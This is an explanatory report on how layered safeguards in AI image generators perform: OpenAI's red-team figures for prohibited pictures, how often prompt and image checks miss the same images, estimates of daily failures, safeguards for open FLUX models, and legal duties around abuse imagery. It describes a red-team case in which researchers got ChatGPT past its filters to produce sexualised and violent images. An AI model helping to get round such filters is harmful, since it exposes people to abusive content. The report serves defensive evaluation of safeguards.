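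OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce prohibited pictures and tested the whole system on them. The table shows the results for the larger of its two models. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of unsafe results the checks stopped.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown | Unsafe results stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4 percent | 89.1 percent | 0.52 percent | 99 percent |
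| Violence and gore | 83.1 percent | 16.3 percent | 0.64 percent | 96 percent |
| Hate | 87.7 percent | 11.9 percent | 0.36 percent | 97 percent |
| Self-harm | 76.6 percent | 22.3 percent | 1.13 percent | 95 percent |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9 percent | 10.2 percent | 2.86 percent | 78 percent |
| All prompts | 77.0 percent | 21.9 percent | 1.09 percent | 95 percent |

A major provider usually blocks sexual prompts, one of the most common kinds of prohibited request, and returns no picture. For violent prompts, it returns a safe picture five times out of six. The difference is probably because sexual content was central to most of the sexual prompts, while a violent scene often has a milder version that the policy permits.

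Some of these rates rest on very few failures. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with one failure in 193 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as almost 3 percent. The previous version's overall rate was 1.64 percent, but OpenAI found no statistically significant change in the share of prohibited pictures shown. Images 2.6, which followed in November 2026, has its own system card.

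### Whether two safeguards fail on the same pictures

A second safeguard helps most when it catches what the first one misses. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports a standard-mode test in which a grader that assessed each image ten times judged that 685 of 3,112 images broke the rules. The image check missed 87 of those 685, and the prompt check missed 156. If the two checks had failed independently, about 20 images would have got past both. The actual number was 27, a small excess that could be due to chance.

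The comparison with "thinking" mode, in which a reasoning model plans the picture first, is more worrying. OpenAI trained that mode to turn prohibited requests into safe ones, which cut the share of images that broke the rules from 22.0 to 6.7 percent. But the two checks together missed 12.5 percent of the remaining prohibited images, compared with 3.9 percent in standard mode. As a result, the share of all test images that were prohibited and undetected was nearly the same in thinking mode (0.84 percent) as in standard mode (0.87 percent).

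If the checks had missed prohibited images at the same rate as in standard mode, the final rate in thinking mode would have been about 0.26 percent. The first layer cut the number of prohibited images by 70 percent, but the complete system was hardly any safer on these prompts.

Steering may also remove the obvious cases before an output check runs, leaving borderline pictures, which are harder to classify. The two safeguards could overlap especially heavily in what they catch if both use the same classifier. For instance, Safe Text embedding Guidance steers by NudeNet's score for exposed body parts. A picture that NudeNet fails to recognise as nude gets little correction during sampling, and a NudeNet check on the finished image would probably pass it too.

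### The daily total

Suppose a service receives 10,000 prohibited requests a day, each of which would produce a prohibited image without steering. Suppose also that steering fails on 16.7 percent of them, as SAFREE with Decoupled Safety Control did on MMA-Diffusion, and that an output check misses 5 percent of prohibited images in general.

| Safeguards | Prohibited images shown per day |
|---|---|
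| Steering only | 1,670 |
| Output check only | 500 |
| Both, failing independently | 84 |
| Both, with the check missing 12.5 percent of steering's failures | 209 |
| Both, with the check missing 30 percent of steering's failures | 501 |

The output check alone reduces the total more than steering alone. Adding steering to the check cuts the total by a factor of six if their failures are independent. In the last row, adding steering makes no difference, because the check would have caught every image that steering prevented.

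To find out which row applies, an operator has to measure the check's miss rate on images where steering has failed, not on a general test set. At a failure rate of 16.7 percent, about 1,200 steered images will supply 200 failures. People would have to identify these by looking at the images, since a classifier would overlook its own misses.

Small failure rates also produce many prohibited pictures in a popular service. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products, or about 570 million a day. If one request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts, and the filters failed at the 1.09 percent rate measured for Images 2.5, the service would show about 620 prohibited pictures a day. The one in 10,000 is invented for illustration, and OpenAI warns that its test prompts don't represent ordinary traffic.

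### A failure in a running service

In June 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, told the BBC that they could get ChatGPT to produce sexualised images and scenes of graphic violence with a simple prompt (Capital FM, *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*). OpenAI said it had taken action after the BBC contacted it.

The service had safeguards at the time. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* reports that OpenAI said it combines automated filters with human oversight, and that its terms prohibit erotica and extremely gory images. Neither report attributes the failure to steering, and OpenAI's system cards from that year describe only checks on prompts and images.

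Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that 99.1 percent of its adversarial test images in standard mode were safe or caught by its checks. Both results can be accurate, because a score on a fixed set of prompts covers only those prompts, while people outside the company can keep trying new ones until something works. An operator therefore needs a way to receive reports and block a newly discovered kind of request within hours. Adding a term to the steering list can help, once the operator has tested the new list.

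### Open models

A developer can include a safeguard in the sampling code, but can't make people who download the model use it. The weights and the sampling program are separate files, and the weights work with any compatible program, including one without the safeguard.

Black Forest Labs, the German company behind FLUX, acknowledges this limit in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). Others can run its open models without its oversight or suitable safeguards, sometimes on home computers. If someone discovers a weakness after release, the company can't recall every copy.

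Its main protections are therefore in the weights. It removes several categories of nude and pornographic images from the training data, then fine-tunes the model to suppress certain concepts. An outside company, Cinder, tested the FLUX.2 models with nearly 4,000 prompts and uploaded pictures, looking for child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent. The fine-tuning reduced successful attacks by 77 to 98 percent, and the released models had less than a tenth as many successful attacks as other popular open models.

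Black Forest Labs reports these figures relative to the most vulnerable model tested and gives no failure rate per prompt, so an operator can't use them to estimate a daily total of failures. The tests also didn't directly measure the effect of retraining the model, although the company expects its safeguards to make misuse harder. The results apply to FLUX.2. The company has since released a newer open model, *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), which includes a base version intended for further training.

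Whether users must apply safety checks depends on the model's licence. The model card for *FLUX.2 [dev]* lists filters for prompts and finished images that come with the code. The licence requires users to run filters or review the images by hand, and Black Forest Labs may contact known users at random to check. It can't check users it doesn't know about, and the card shows more than 223,000 downloads in a month. Two smaller FLUX.2 models use the Apache 2.0 licence, whose standard terms have no such requirement.

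The card doesn't mention steering either. Like the first FLUX, FLUX.2 [dev] was trained with guidance built in, so an operator can't simply add a method that needs a separate prediction made without the prompt. A company that builds a service on an open model has to choose, install and test its own safeguards. But it controls the sampling code on its own servers, so its customers can't turn off steering there, just as they couldn't in a closed service.

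### Content for which no failure is acceptable

For some content, an operator can reasonably accept a low failure rate. If a battle scene occasionally contains more blood than the rules allow, the harm is small and the user can report it. Black Forest Labs lets developers adjust its gore filter to suit their own risks and legitimate uses.

Sexual images of real people are more serious, because one failure can harm someone who never used the service. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms that host users' content to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

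Making child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime, even with an image generator. The US federal definition, in section 2256 of title 18, includes computer-generated images indistinguishable from pictures of a real minor. Section 2258A requires online providers that learn of apparent cases to report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 criminalises making an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child.

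No rate in the worked sum would be acceptable for this material, and an output check comes too late to prevent the image from being made, so the service has to refuse the request before sampling starts. Refusal will sometimes fail, so the service still needs later checks and should report and investigate each failure as an incident. Steering can reduce the damage when an earlier check misses something. The usual way to measure that reduction involves turning the safeguard off and counting prohibited images, which could itself be illegal, so an operator needs legal advice before any testing in this category.

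The standard tool for finding abuse images, hash matching, compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes combining it with a classifier, made by the child-safety organisation Thorn, that looks for new material in uploads. Hash matching can catch a known image that a user uploads for editing, but a newly generated picture has no fingerprint on file, so the output check for new pictures depends entirely on a classifier.

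Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five such classifiers on the market and calls on their makers to publish separate results for photographs and AI-generated images. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its own classifier, with sections on testing and known limitations. An operator choosing a classifier should ask specifically for its miss rate on AI-generated images, since an image generator produces only those.
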